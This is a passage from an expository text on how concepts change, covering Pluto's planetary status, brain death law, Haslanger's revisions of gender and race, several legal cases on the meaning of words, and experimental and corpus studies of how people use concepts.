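| Earth | 1 | 1 | 0.0012 | about 800 |
| Mars | 0.107 | 1.52 | 0.0020 | about 54 |
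| Pluto | 0.0022 | 39.5 | 0.077 | about 0.03 |
| Pluto, if it were where the Earth is | 0.0022 | 1 | 0.0012 | about 1.8 |

A body passes if the last figure is above 1. The Sun's eight planets all pass easily, and so do all 5,443 planets of other stars that Margot and colleagues checked. But Pluto would also pass if it orbited where the Earth does, and the Earth would fail if it were 400 times as far from the Sun. Margot and colleagues reply that astronomers already name many things by their location. They also offer a simpler definition. It requires only that a body orbit a star, a stellar remnant or a brown dwarf (an object between a planet and a star in mass), and that its mass be between 10²³ kg and 13 times Jupiter's. Pluto's mass is about 1.3 × 10²² kg, so it would fail this test wherever it orbited.

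To check that they hadn't just drawn a line that suited them, they ran a clustering program on the 18 most massive bodies that orbit the Sun. Using the figures in the table's last column, the program put the eight planets in one group and the rest in another, with a gap of about a thousandfold between them. The gap is real, but the grouping depends on what they chose to measure. When they used mass alone, three groups fitted as well as two, with the giant planets separated from the rocky ones. A program that compared glaciers and atmospheres might group Pluto with Mars.

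Margot and Gladman submitted a resolution to the IAU, which didn't put it to a vote in 2024. The next General Assembly is in 2027.

### Pluto's status in 2026

In April 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate committee that he was "very much in the camp of 'make Pluto a planet again'". Scientific American reports that the senator who had asked the question represents Kansas, where Tombaugh once lived, and that Isaacman wanted Tombaugh to get the credit he deserved. But Tombaugh discovered the same body whether or not astronomers classify it as a planet.

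The scientific argument is mostly about consistency. Pearson (2026), in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*, explains that reinstating Pluto could also make planets of more than 100 other bodies, including the Moon. The planetary scientist Paul Byrne doesn't mind having that many planets. He told the Taipei Times (2026) that there are 1,025 species of Pokémon and no child has ever complained to him that this is too many. Brown, in *Pluto still isn’t a planet*, doesn't object to the number either, but argues that anyone who counts Pluto as a planet must also count the Moon.

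That isn't quite right, because the committee's first draft in 2006 admitted Pluto and excluded satellites. Brown could answer that a definition that excludes satellites already depends on what a body orbits. Supporters of such a definition could then no longer object to the IAU's third condition by arguing that only a body's own properties should count.

### How ventilators divided death

Before the 1950s, breathing, heartbeat and brain function nearly always stopped within minutes of one another. The brainstem drives breathing, so if it fails, the blood runs short of oxygen and the heart stops. If the heart stops first, the brain loses its blood supply and soon fails too. A doctor who found that one of the three had stopped for good could infer the loss of the other two, so nobody had to say which one defined death.

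A ventilator breaks this chain by pumping air into the lungs. The heart makes its own rhythm, so it can keep beating after the brain has stopped working, as long as it gets oxygen. By the 1960s, hospitals had patients who were warm and had a pulse but would never wake up or breathe unaided.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed treating these patients as dead. Doctors had to find that the patient responded to nothing, didn't move, had no reflexes and couldn't breathe without the machine, then repeat the tests a day later. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the result. Doctors also had to rule out sedative drugs and a very low body temperature, which can mimic the condition.

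The committee gave two reasons for changing the definition. Keeping such patients on ventilators burdened families and hospitals, and the old criteria could cause disputes when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. These are reasons to want a decision, but they aren't evidence about whether the patients were dead. The philosopher Hans Jonas soon objected that since nobody knows exactly where life ends, doctors should give patients the benefit of the doubt. He was willing to let doctors switch the ventilator off, but he opposed declaring a patient dead and then keeping it on so that surgeons could take the organs.

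### The Uniform Determination of Death Act

In the United States, each state decides what counts as death. Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, describes how the commission that drafts model laws for the states produced the Act in 1980, together with the national associations of lawyers and doctors and a presidential commission. Most states adopted it. Under the Act, a person is dead after either

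1. the irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions, or
2. the irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem.

Its supporters didn't think they were changing what death is. They argued that the brain makes the body's parts work together as one organism, so a person whose whole brain has failed has died in the same sense as one whose heart has stopped for good. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, explains that they relied on evidence that the body soon dies once the brain fails. This turned out to be wrong, since some bodies have lived for years after a diagnosis of brain death.

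The best-known case is that of Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old who bled heavily and went into cardiac arrest after throat surgery in Oakland, California, in December 2013. Doctors declared her brain dead, a judge upheld the finding, and the authorities issued a death certificate. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she was legally alive because state law forbids doctors to declare death by brain criteria if this would violate the patient's religious beliefs. Over the next four years she grew and went through puberty. The neurologist Alan Shewmon concluded from her family's videos that she sometimes moved when asked to, but no independent examination confirmed this. She died under New Jersey law in June 2018, and the state issued a second death certificate.

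If Jahi McMath was alive, a lawsuit against the hospital could claim the cost of decades of care, but if she was dead, California law capped most of what her family could recover at $250,000. By Field's rule for words with more than one candidate referent, "Jahi McMath was dead in 2015" may have been neither true nor false, but a court deciding on damages has to decide whether she was dead.

Her puberty suggests that part of her brain was working, because puberty depends on hormones that the hypothalamus controls. The Hastings Center reports that about half of patients diagnosed as brain dead still have some function in the hypothalamus. So the doctors' tests don't establish that "all functions of the entire brain" have ceased. But the Act also requires doctors to follow accepted medical standards, which don't require them to test the hypothalamus.

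### Why the revision stalled

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, as the drafting commission is now called, set up a committee to revise the Act. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists the questions before the committee, including whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". A function has stopped irreversibly if nobody could restart it, and permanently if it won't restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it. Suppose a man's heart stopped five minutes ago and he had refused resuscitation in advance. His circulation has stopped permanently, though perhaps not irreversibly. If "permanent" is the test, he counts as dead partly because he refused resuscitation.

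One proposal replaced "all functions of the entire brain" with the conditions doctors test for: permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and permanent loss of brainstem reflexes. The National Catholic Bioethics Center, in *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023), objected that a person in a coma is by definition still alive. In doing so, the center settled the question by definition and ignored the other two conditions. But it was right that the proposal would lower the legal standard, even if hospital practice stayed the same.

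The commission paused the work in 2023. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, who led the drafting committee, confirmed the pause in *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024). Scientific American reports that the commission feared views about death were too diverse for many states to adopt a revision. One of the sharpest divisions in a survey by Ariane Lewis, which NYU Langone describes, was over whether doctors should need the family's consent to stop a ventilator after a declaration of death. Patient advocacy groups wanted this requirement, and medical organisations did not. The model Act still had its 1980 wording in 2026.

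The IAU could adopt its definition of a planet by a majority vote of the members present, but the commission needed dozens of state legislatures to agree to its definition of death. Any state that disagreed would have continued to treat some patients as alive whom neighbouring states treated as dead.

### Four views of death

Defenders of the whole-brain view can no longer rely on the claim that the body soon fails without the brain. Some now say a person is dead once they have permanently lost both the capacity for consciousness and the drive to breathe. British doctors use a standard of this kind, and it fits the usual tests better than the American Act does. Its defenders still have to explain why these two functions matter and those of the hypothalamus don't.

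On the higher-brain view, which the ethicist Robert Veatch defended, permanent loss of consciousness is enough for death. This explains why people care more about the brain than the kidneys. It also implies that a permanently unconscious patient who breathes unaided is dead, but hardly anyone would be willing to bury such a patient. A defender can reply that the person has died and the organism hasn't, but then "death" refers to two different events.

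On the circulatory view, a body that heals its wounds, fights infections and grows is alive until its circulation stops for good. Shewmon originally accepted brain death but later adopted this view. The circulatory view agrees with older practice, but it implies that surgeons who take a heart from a brain-dead donor kill the donor, which would break transplant medicine's rule that donors must be dead first.

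| Patient | Wording of the Act | Doctors' usual tests | Higher brain | Circulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently unconscious, breathes unaided | Alive | Alive | Dead | Alive |
| On a ventilator, only the hypothalamus works | Alive | Dead | Dead | Alive |
| On a ventilator, no brain function at all | Dead | Dead | Dead | Alive |

Others think that "death" no longer marks a single morally important line. In 1993 Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody proposed using a different criterion for each decision. Roughly, doctors may stop treatment without the family's agreement once consciousness has gone for good, surgeons may take organs once the patient meets the usual tests for brain death, and an undertaker may begin work once the heart has stopped. Robert Truog and Franklin Miller go further. They think that brain-dead donors are alive, but that surgeons may still take their organs if the donors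 consented.

This last approach seems the most promising for doctors, who can act on each answer at a different time. It works less well for a life-insurance company, which needs one date and cares more that everyone uses the same date than which date it is.

### What depended on each word

Suppose a woman had wanted spacecraft to visit every planet. In August 2006 Pluto was the only one left, and NASA's probe was seven months into its journey there. The vote that month fulfilled her wish by redefining "planet" to exclude Pluto. She would presumably still have waited for the photographs, because she wanted to see those nine worlds and reclassifying one didn't change that. Some people lost something they valued, such as Americans who were proud that one of their countrymen had found a planet, but nobody had a duty to Pluto that ended with the vote.

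Many of a doctor's duties to a patient end at death. A hospital that promised in 1940 to treat a patient until death had no need to say whether it meant until she could never wake again, her brain failed, or her heart stopped. By 1970 these could happen years apart, and the hospital had to ask which of them had been its reason for stopping. The loss of consciousness may be what counted if the hospital stopped because treatment could no longer do her any good, or the heartbeat if it stopped because there was no longer a living body to treat. The promise alone couldn't settle this, and the people who made it may never have considered the question.

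### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

Philosophers of technology have terms for such cases. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster, 2023) distinguishes three problems that a new technology can cause.

- In a conceptual gap, people have no concept for the new thing.
- In a conceptual overlap, more than one existing concept seems to fit, and people don't know which to use.
- In a conceptual misalignment, an existing concept seems to fit, but using it conflicts with values that people would hold on reflection.

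Hopster warns that people can disagree about which problem they have. Some philosophers say the first ventilated patients revealed a conceptual gap, which doctors filled with the new concept of brain death. "Overlap" seems more accurate, since families already had the concepts "alive" and "dead", and each fitted the patients in some respects. The difference matters in practice because a new term can fill a gap, but calling a patient "brain dead" didn't tell her family whether she was dead.

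A critic like Shewmon would say that the overlap has since become a misalignment. Hospitals apply the term "brain death" every day without difficulty, but in his view they are misclassifying living patients. This problem is the hardest of the three to notice because people at the bedside already have a term to use.

Hopster treats "planet" as a concept that better telescopes disrupted. Most people had assumed there were only a few planets, but astronomers were finding hundreds of bodies like Pluto. Hopster accepts that the IAU changed the subject, as Strawson said explication does, but thinks the change was worth making because the new subject is better for science. That is a good defence when the purpose is science, but it wouldn't reassure a family to hear that the hospital now used "death" to mean something different and more useful.

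### Improving a concept and adapting it

Conceptual engineers usually aim to improve a concept. Some philosophers of technology think people more often aim to adapt one, to keep it working after circumstances have changed. Brain death is their main example. In 1940 doctors could tell the living from the dead well enough. Ventilators made this harder, and the brain-death criteria made it easier again. The criteria left doctors better off than in 1960, but no better off than in 1940.

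Value translation is closer to adapting a concept than to improving one, because a person whose ontology has changed usually wants to keep valuing what she valued before rather than get better values. Adaptation also supplies a standard of success, which is whether the new concept serves the old purposes as well as the old one did.

By that standard, the Harvard committee did more than adapt the concept of death. Doctors had long used the concept to decide when to stop treatment, and families had used it to decide when to hold a funeral, but in 1940 hardly anyone needed it to decide when surgeons could remove a beating heart. The need for organs may be a good reason to change the rules about donation, but it doesn't help us work out what a hospital meant in 1940 when it promised to treat a patient until death.

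## Revising social concepts for moral and political ends

The Harvard committee that redefined death gave practical reasons for doing so, including disputes over organs. The philosopher Sally Haslanger goes further and proposes redefining "woman", "man" and "race" with the open aim of helping to end injustice. Philosophers use the term "ameliorative revision" for changing a concept so that it better serves a moral, political or practical aim.

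### Asking what a concept is for

In *Gender and Race*, Haslanger (2000) distinguishes three ways to approach a question such as "What is race?" We can work out what people have in mind when they use the word, or investigate which kind of thing, if any, they apply it to. Haslanger takes the third approach, which is to ask what we need the concept for and which concept would best serve that purpose.

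Her purpose is to explain lasting inequalities between males and females, and between people of different skin colours. She uses "male" and "female" for bodies, and "man" and "woman" for social positions. Roughly, someone is a woman if

- people regularly see or imagine her as having bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction,
- the dominant beliefs of her society mark people with those features out for positions that are in fact subordinate, and
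- this helps to keep her in a subordinate position in at least one respect.

The definition of a man replaces "female" with "male" and "subordinate" with "privileged". Haslanger defines a race as a group whose members are subordinated or privileged partly because people see them as having bodily features that suggest ancestors from a certain region. By this definition, the Irish were once a race in the United States but no longer are. Haslanger suggests calling a group an ethnicity if people see its members as having such features but the members are neither subordinated nor privileged.

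Haslanger's definition of a woman solves a problem that had troubled feminist philosophers. Women in China in the 1790s and in the United States in the 1990s led such different lives that it was hard to name anything social they had in common. Haslanger answers that their societies disadvantaged them in some way because of their sex. Her definition implies that a just society would have females but no women, and she thinks feminists should try to bring that about.

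### What people say and what they do

Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, separates the manifest concept, which people think they use, from the operative concept, which their practice follows, and the target concept, which they should use. At her son's school, the manifest concept of tardiness was arriving after the 8:25 bell. The operative concept depended on when his teacher handed in the attendance sheet. On Wednesdays this happened after first period, so her son assured her that nobody was ever tardy on a Wednesday. To find the target concept, the school would have to ask why it recorded lateness.

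When the manifest and operative concepts differ, people can disagree about which is the real one. Haslanger imagines a university that lets teachers give an "incomplete" only to students who have handed in 80 per cent of the work. Many teachers give it to students who have done less. Strict colleagues would call those incompletes mistakes, while others would say the practice shows what an incomplete is. Both sides could know everything about the rule and the practice and still disagree.

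The same gap can occur in a moral principle. Haslanger quotes the philosopher Charles Mills's summary of Enlightenment politics: "all persons are equal, but only white males are persons". Someone who inherits the principle that all persons are equal can keep the manifest concept of a person and condemn the practice of excluding women and non-white men, but translating the principle from that practice alone would preserve the exclusion.

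### Objections to Haslanger's definitions

Jennifer Saul and Mari Mikkola object that Haslanger's definitions are far from ordinary use. Mikkola points out that most people seem to think women are simply human females. Haslanger would have to say that a female who had never been disadvantaged for being female wasn't a woman, and few speakers would agree. Saul adds that for some political purposes we wouldn't want "woman" to imply subordination. Under Haslanger's definition, a teacher who told a girl that she would grow up to be a woman and nobody's inferior would be contradicting herself.

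Haslanger had anticipated such objections in 2000, when she wrote that she wasn't trying to capture what people mean, and that her theory wasn't about females who aren't oppressed. By 2005 she thought her definitions might also describe what people had been talking about all along, just as chemists discovered what "water" applies to. That defence is weaker, because the people everyone calls women also share a simpler feature, being female, so we need a further reason to pick out one shared feature over another.

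Saul (2006), in a paper also called *Gender and Race*, suggests that ordinary speakers may not have concepts of race and gender. If they don't, there is no shared concept for Haslanger's definitions to depart from or uncover. Haslanger (2009), in *Language, Politics and "The Folk"*, accepts much of Saul's criticism but still sees something valuable in her own accounts.

Jenkins (2016), in *Amelioration and Inclusion*, objects instead that Haslanger's definition leaves out many trans women. She uses the term for people who were categorised as male at birth and later came to identify as women. The definition includes a trans woman only if people usually take her to have female bodily features and she is subordinated partly for that reason. It leaves out one who has told nobody that she is a woman, one whom others see as a man pretending to be a woman, and one whose friends accept her as a woman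 whatever her body is like.

Haslanger could answer that she is describing an unjust system, so being left out of one of its categories is no insult. Jenkins replies that Haslanger makes this the central sense of "woman", so that many trans women would be women only in a secondary sense. Changing the list of features wouldn't help, because people can't subordinate someone for a gender identity they know nothing about.

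Jenkins therefore proposes two equally important concepts. Gender as class is close to Haslanger's original concept. Gender as identity concerns how a person experiences and responds to the social world. Roughly, someone has a woman's gender identity if her inner map of that world has formed to guide a person whom society classes as a woman.

In her paper, Jenkins assumes without argument that trans women are women, so a reader who rejects this premise won't see their exclusion as a fault. Kirkland (2018), in *Feminist Aims and a Trans-Inclusive Definition of "Woman"*, objects that Jenkins also doesn't explain why the exclusion conflicts with Haslanger's feminist aims. Kirkland argues that it does, partly because denying trans identities reinforces ideas that perpetuate violence. Bogardus (2019), in *Some Internal Problems with Revisionary Gender Concepts*, criticises both Jenkins's and Haslanger's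 definitions. Haslanger, in a chapter of *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, edited by Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), conceded to Jenkins that her own early definitions can expose what is wrong with present practices but are not adequate replacements.

A critic might also accuse Haslanger of winning a political argument by definition, since nobody who accepts her definition can deny that women are subordinate. But "women are subordinate" would then be true whatever the world is like. People could still dispute how many females are women in her sense, and they would need evidence about pay, violence and the law to settle it.

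The accusation has more force against Haslanger's choice of words. She says she would use different terms if someone else were determined to keep "man" and "woman", but she sees a rhetorical advantage in the familiar ones because she wants people to rethink who they are. A listener who missed the redefinition could end up believing something she hadn't argued for. She sets two conditions for reusing an everyday word. The word's central functions must stay the same, which is a version of topic continuity, and the politics of the change must be acceptable. People with different politics will disagree about whether a revision meets the second condition.

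### Race after the biology failed

Many European thinkers once believed that races differed by nature in both character and appearance. Kant, for example, thought climate had given each race lasting traits of body and mind. Haslanger takes it as established that no racial genes produce the mixture of physical and cultural traits people associate with races. She also notes that Brazilians and Americans use different criteria for who counts as Black.

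Philosophers disagree about whether races exist. Eliminativists, such as Kwame Anthony Appiah in his early work, hold that nothing in the world fits what people have meant by "race", so there are no races, just as there is no phlogiston. Social constructionists such as Haslanger hold that races are real social groups. If officials deleted "race" from every record, they would find it harder to check whether a bank was turning down more Black applicants than white ones with the same income.

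Others defend a thin biological concept. Michael Hardimon suggests that a race is a group whose members share a pattern of visible features and a common ancestry, and whose ancestors came from a particular part of the world. This definition implies nothing about anyone's intelligence or character. Defenders of biological races sometimes cite a 2002 genetic study by Noah Rosenberg and colleagues, who sampled 1,056 people from 52 populations. About 93 to 95 per cent of the genetic variation lay within populations. When the researchers set a computer program to find five groups, the groups roughly matched Africa, western and southern Eurasia, East Asia, Oceania and the Americas. When they set it to find six, the extra group consisted largely of the Kalash, a small population in Pakistan. As with the program that sorted the planets, the groups depend partly on what the researchers asked for.

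These positions conflict less than they seem to, because there could be no races in Kant's sense, several in Hardimon's and several different ones in Haslanger's. Much of the remaining dispute is about which sense the word "race" should have, and the choice can matter a great deal in law.

In 1987 the United States Supreme Court heard the case of Majid Al-Khazraji, a professor born in Iraq who said his college had refused him tenure because he was an Arab. He had sued under a civil-rights law from just after the Civil War that forbids racial discrimination. The defendants argued that Arabs are Caucasians, so discrimination against them by other Caucasians couldn't be racial. The judges unanimously let the suit proceed. They found that nineteenth-century reference books had listed Arabs, Germans and Finns as races, and concluded that Congress had meant to protect people from discrimination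 because of their ancestry or ethnic characteristics, whether or not modern scientists would call it racial.

The law survived the failure of the science because it was about how people treat one another. The important difference from phlogiston is that people who believed in races built schools, neighbourhoods and marriage laws around them, whereas believing in phlogiston didn't change what candles contained. When the belief in races turned out to be false, the people who had suffered from it still needed a word for what had happened to them.

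### Rape within marriage

Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, wrote that a husband couldn't be guilty of raping his wife, because by marrying him she had given consent she couldn't take back. English courts accepted this rule for centuries, though later judges made exceptions, such as when a court had ordered the couple to live apart. In 1989 a man forced his way into his wife's parents' house, where she had gone to live, and tried to rape her. In *R v R* (1991), the House of Lords unanimously upheld his conviction. Lord Keith wrote that marriage had become a partnership of equals and that no reasonable person still believed a wife consented to sex in all circumstances.

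A 1976 Act defined rape as "unlawful" intercourse without consent, and the defence argued that "unlawful" meant outside marriage. The House of Lords decided that the word added nothing, and Parliament removed it in 1994.

Haslanger thinks that in a sense the judges both changed the concept of rape and finally applied it correctly. In her chapter in Burgess and colleagues' edited volume, she writes that the content of "rape" has changed, but that people who left out forced sex within marriage were also wrong about rape. There is a good case for calling the decision a correction, because Hale's rule depended on a claim about consent that the Lords could reject while still defining rape by the lack of consent. On the other hand, a lawyer who told a client in 1900 that husbands were exempt was reporting the law accurately.

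The answer mattered to the husband because, if the judges had changed the law in 1991, they seemed to be punishing him for something that wasn't a crime in 1989. He took this argument to the European Court of Human Rights and lost in 1995. The court held that English judges had been narrowing the exemption for years, so he could have foreseen that they would abolish it. Justice Holmes had let William McBoyle go because McBoyle couldn't have got fair warning from the word "vehicle". The European judges also decided their case on fair warning, so they didn't have to settle whether the concept had changed.

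### Marriage

The Netherlands opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2001, and Massachusetts did so in 2004. In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the United States Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that every state had to do the same. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, argued that marriage had always meant the union of a man and a woman, and that the Constitution left the states free to keep that definition. Justice Kennedy, for the majority, replied that marriage had changed before, for example when the law stopped absorbing a wife's legal identity into her husband's. He also argued that if past practice alone defined a right, a group's past exclusion would justify continuing to exclude it. Roberts answered that none of the earlier changes had altered the core of marriage.

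Derek Ball, in another chapter of the volume that Burgess and colleagues edited, argues that supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage used "marriage" with the same meaning and disagreed about marriage itself. Opponents often said that supporters were changing the word's meaning, but Ball argues that this can't explain how people argued. Suppose an opponent says that the purpose of marriage is to produce children. If she uses "marriage" for a status open only to a man and a woman, a supporter can agree, because he is talking about a different status. If she uses it in his sense, she is saying something he obviously rejects and that doesn't follow from his view. Her remark would be pointless either way, yet both sides treated such remarks as relevant.

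He also thinks that the claims people come to accept in a debate like this help to fix what the word meant all along. This is harder to accept, because if opponents had won everyone over, then by the same reasoning they would have been right about marriage from the start. Physicists' later choice of proper mass couldn't settle what Newton had meant, and it is hard to see why a vote or a change of opinion could settle what "marriage" had meant.

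Haslanger suggests that when people revise a concept, its role may be what stays the same. People use the concept of a family to organise who raises children, shares an income and looks after the old. She imagines a man called Albert who counts only a married man and woman and their biological children as a real family. He and his neighbours can agree about who lives in each house and what they do for one another, but they disagree about which ways of living society ought to support. Knowing what the concept is for doesn't settle that disagreement.

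### "Woman" in the Equality Act

In 2018 the Scottish Parliament set a target for women to make up half of the non-executive members of public boards. Official guidance counted a trans woman as a woman if she had a gender recognition certificate, which changes a person's legal sex under the Gender Recognition Act 2004. The campaign group For Women Scotland challenged the guidance, and on 16 April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that "woman", "man" and "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex, even if a person has a certificate.

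The Equality Act defines a woman as "a female of any age", but the dispute was over who counted as female. The Scottish government relied on the 2004 Act, under which someone with a certificate takes on the acquired gender "for all purposes" unless the law provides otherwise, and the Equality Act did not expressly do so. The judges held that the Equality Act makes sense only if "sex" means biological sex. For example, it protects women from discrimination because of pregnancy, and on the government's reading a pregnant trans man with a certificate would lose that protection. Employers and service providers would also have to treat trans people differently depending on whether they had a certificate, a confidential document that employers and providers usually couldn't ask to see.

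The judges said they weren't defining "woman" outside the Act, and stressed that the Act still protects trans people from discrimination based on gender reassignment. Supporters welcomed the ruling as a clear basis for single-sex services. Critics said the ruling took away much of the point of a certificate and would shut trans people out of places they had used for years.

Later that month the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Act, said in interim guidance that trans women shouldn't be allowed to use women's toilets and changing rooms in workplaces and in services open to the public. Campaigners challenged the guidance in court. The commission sent ministers a draft of a full code of practice in September 2025 and withdrew the interim guidance the following month.

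The definitions of Haslanger, Jenkins and the court give different answers for each of these people.

| Person | Haslanger (2000) | Jenkins, gender as identity | Equality Act, as the court read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans woman whom others take to be female and subordinate for it | Woman | Woman | Not a woman |
| Trans woman whom others take to be a man | Not a woman | Woman | Not a woman |
| Trans man whom others take to be male | Not a woman | Not a woman | Woman |
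| Female who identifies as a woman and has never been subordinated for her sex | Not a woman | Woman | Woman |

### Disagreement about what counts as success

Priestley and Lavoisier disagreed about phlogiston, but both thought that a good theory of burning should explain what happened in their experiments. People who argue about "woman" often share no such test. Some want the concept to explain subordination, some want it to respect how people identify, and some want it to pick out people with certain bodies and the needs that go with them. A definition that succeeds by one standard can fail by another. The judges had a narrower test, whether the Act worked as a whole, and could apply it without deciding what an equality law ought to achieve.

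Such disputes can end, and hardly anyone in Britain now thinks that *R v R* made the concept of rape worse. But Brigandt's rule for scientific concepts, that a change should be judged by the goals people had when it began, does not clearly settle whether this change was an improvement. If the law of rape had always been meant to protect a woman's right to refuse, the Lords improved it. Historians have argued that early rape law also protected the interests of fathers and husbands, and by that standard the Lords made it worse. We approve of the change because we think the law should protect a woman's right to refuse, and not those interests.

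Suppose the founder of a women's refuge is still alive, and her trustees ask her whom she meant it to admit. Even if her answer is clear, the trustees will still have to decide whether to follow it if some of them think her reason was bad.

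## Experiments and text studies on how speakers use changing concepts

If the founder of the refuge had died, her trustees might have used what most people mean by "woman". Philosophers often make claims about what most people mean by a word, usually based on their own sense of it. Psychologists and philosophers have now tested some of these claims by experiment, and historians have begun to use computers to track how scientific words are used across decades of articles.

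### Catoblepas and wildebeest

Kripke supported the causal theory of reference with an example about tigers, which *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) recounts. In the example, tigers turn out to have three legs and no stripes, and an optical illusion has fooled everyone. Kripke thought "tiger" would still refer to these animals. On the rival descriptive theory, there would be no tigers, since nothing would fit the description people had in mind.

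Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016), argue that both theories are in a sense correct. One of their test words was "catoblepas", a medieval name for a bull-like animal with a head too heavy to lift and a gaze that killed. Nothing fits that description, but the story probably began with people who had seen wildebeest. Participants tended to reject the sentence "Catoblepas exist" and to accept "Catoblepas are wildebeest". Wildebeest exist, so these answers conflict if the word refers to the same thing in both sentences. Nichols and his colleagues conclude that a kind term sometimes refers to whatever its first users encountered and sometimes to whatever fits the description, depending on the conversation.

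People may accept the second sentence only as a loose way of saying that the storytellers had seen wildebeest, and agreeing with a sentence is a crude measure of what a word refers to. But historians of chemistry talk in much the same way. They write that phlogiston doesn't exist, and some also write that a chemist's phlogiston was hydrogen. If Nichols and his colleagues are right, whether a concept counts as eliminated can depend on which question someone has just asked.

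### Two senses of "water"

In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt reported that beliefs about H₂O only partly explain which liquids people call water. Her participants thought tea contained a larger share of H₂O than swamp water, but they called only the swamp water "water".

Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2017), in *Water is and is not H2O*, ran four studies based on Putnam's Twin Earth. Most participants thought that the water-like liquid there is water in one sense but not in another, whereas Putnam expected people to say that it isn't water. Tobia and colleagues infer that people have two criteria for belonging to a natural kind, one based on appearance and the other on deeper causal properties. Jussi Haukioja and two colleagues (2021) also found that both appearance and deep structure affect people's judgements, but in their results the judgements come in degrees, depending on how closely a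 new sample resembles the familiar ones. These graded judgements are harder to explain if "water" simply has two meanings, as "bank" does.

A defender of the causal theory of reference can reply that a word's reference doesn't depend on what ordinary people think it is, because they leave such questions to experts. This is reasonable for gold, but Putnam supported his theory by asking readers to share his judgement about Twin Earth, so he can't dismiss everyone who judges differently. Gouvêa and Brigandt add that philosophers who used the causal theory to keep reference stable through scientific revolutions were motivated by a commitment to scientific realism, not by the history of any concept. Sankey's compromise between the causal and descriptive theories fits the experiments better, because the description could concern appearance in one conversation and structure in another.

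The two criteria match two sorts of reason for wanting something. The thirsty traveller on Twin Earth wanted water in the sense of appearance, and the couple who bought wedding rings wanted gold in the sense of structure. Someone who knows about both senses can say which they mean. A speaker in 1750 had no reason to, since every sample of water they had encountered met both criteria. The participants read about the difference just before they answered, so their answers are evidence about how people use a word once they know that something can meet one criterion without the other, but much weaker evidence about what the word referred to before then.

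### Teaching people that Pluto isn't a planet

Landes and Reuter (2025), in *Conceptual Revision in Action*, tested whether adults adopt a revised concept when someone explains it to them. They chose "planet", which astronomers no longer apply to Pluto, and "dinosaur", which palaeontologists now apply to birds. Astronomers gave "planet" a new definition, whereas palaeontologists kept their definition of "dinosaur" and found that birds meet it.

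In December 2022, Landes and Reuter had participants from an online survey site read either an explanation of about 200 words or a longer version with pictures. Between two hours and three days later, the participants took a seemingly unrelated survey from a different account. Landes and Reuter hid the connection because people who guess a study's purpose often give the answer they think the researchers want. They compared 548 of these participants with 361 people who had read neither version. Each person did one of three tasks.

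- **Sorting:** Choose which of four things are planets, or which are dinosaurs. The choices included Pluto or a seagull.
- **Completion:** Finish the sentence "Pluto is ..." or "Dinosaurs are ...".
- **Features:** Name three things that come to mind about Pluto or dinosaurs.

People who had read an explanation did much better at sorting, for both concepts. They were also less likely to call Pluto a planet in the completion and feature tasks, by about 20 percentage points. But they were about as likely as anyone else to write that dinosaurs are extinct. (A few people thought the question about Pluto was about Mickey Mouse's dog.)

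Landes and Reuter suspect that the pictures helped with "planet", because only the group that saw them improved significantly on all three tasks. The evidence is weak, because a direct comparison of the two versions found no significant difference on any task.

In a follow-up with 180 people, 49 per cent already agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, but only 16 per cent agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. So the explanation may have worked better for Pluto because many readers had heard it before. People may also find it easier to narrow a concept than to broaden one, although the follow-up couldn't settle this.

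One objection is that the participants learned a fact and kept their old concept. In reply, Landes and Reuter rely on the view that a person's concept consists of the information that comes to mind quickly and in any context. Someone may know that France's longest border is with Brazil, because of French Guiana, and still think of Paris when they hear "France". On this view, the completion and feature tasks measure concepts, while the sorting task may measure only what people know. Participants might also have ended up with two concepts for one word, like a cook who knows that botanists call a tomato a fruit. Earlier work by Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel suggests that this is common, since adults who learn a scientific concept seem to suppress their childhood one without losing it. Fischer (2020), in *Conceptual control*, draws on related experiments to ask how far people can control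 their own concepts. He advises against giving a word a new sense that works only if people suppress features of its dominant sense.

This matters for values because people act on what comes to mind as well as on the beliefs they would state if asked. In the town with the blessed wells, some people might sincerely tell the chemist that there are no spirits, then walk past three clean wells to draw water from a blessed one.

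### Following a word through a century of physics

Researchers can't run experiments on speakers who have died, but they can study what those speakers wrote. In *Tracing the Development of the Virtual Particle Concept Using Semantic Change Detection*, Zichert and Wüthrich (2024) studied how physicists have used the word "virtual". A virtual particle occurs only in an unobservable intermediate stage of a process, and philosophers still dispute whether such particles are real. Zichert and Wüthrich searched nearly 700,000 articles published in eight *Physical Review* journals between 1924 and 2022. They found the word 126,540 times and analysed its use in three steps.

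1. A language model called BERT turns each occurrence into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so similar uses get similar lists.
2. Averaging the lists for each year and comparing one year with the next shows whether the main use has shifted.
3. Sorting all the occurrences into N groups of similar uses shows how varied the uses are in a given year. If *p* is the share of that year's occurrences in each group, the measure is −Σ *p* log *p* / log N. With two groups, it is 1 when the uses divide equally and about 0.47 when they divide 90 to 10.

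The main use of "virtual" shifted erratically until around 1950 and then became steadier, while the variety of uses kept growing. These results are compatible because new uses can appear without displacing the main one. A simpler count of the nouns that "virtual" describes is consistent with them. The most common was "cathode" in the 1920s and "height" in the 1930s and 1940s. It has been "photon" in every decade since the 1950s, after Richard Feynman published the diagrams that made virtual particles a standard tool.

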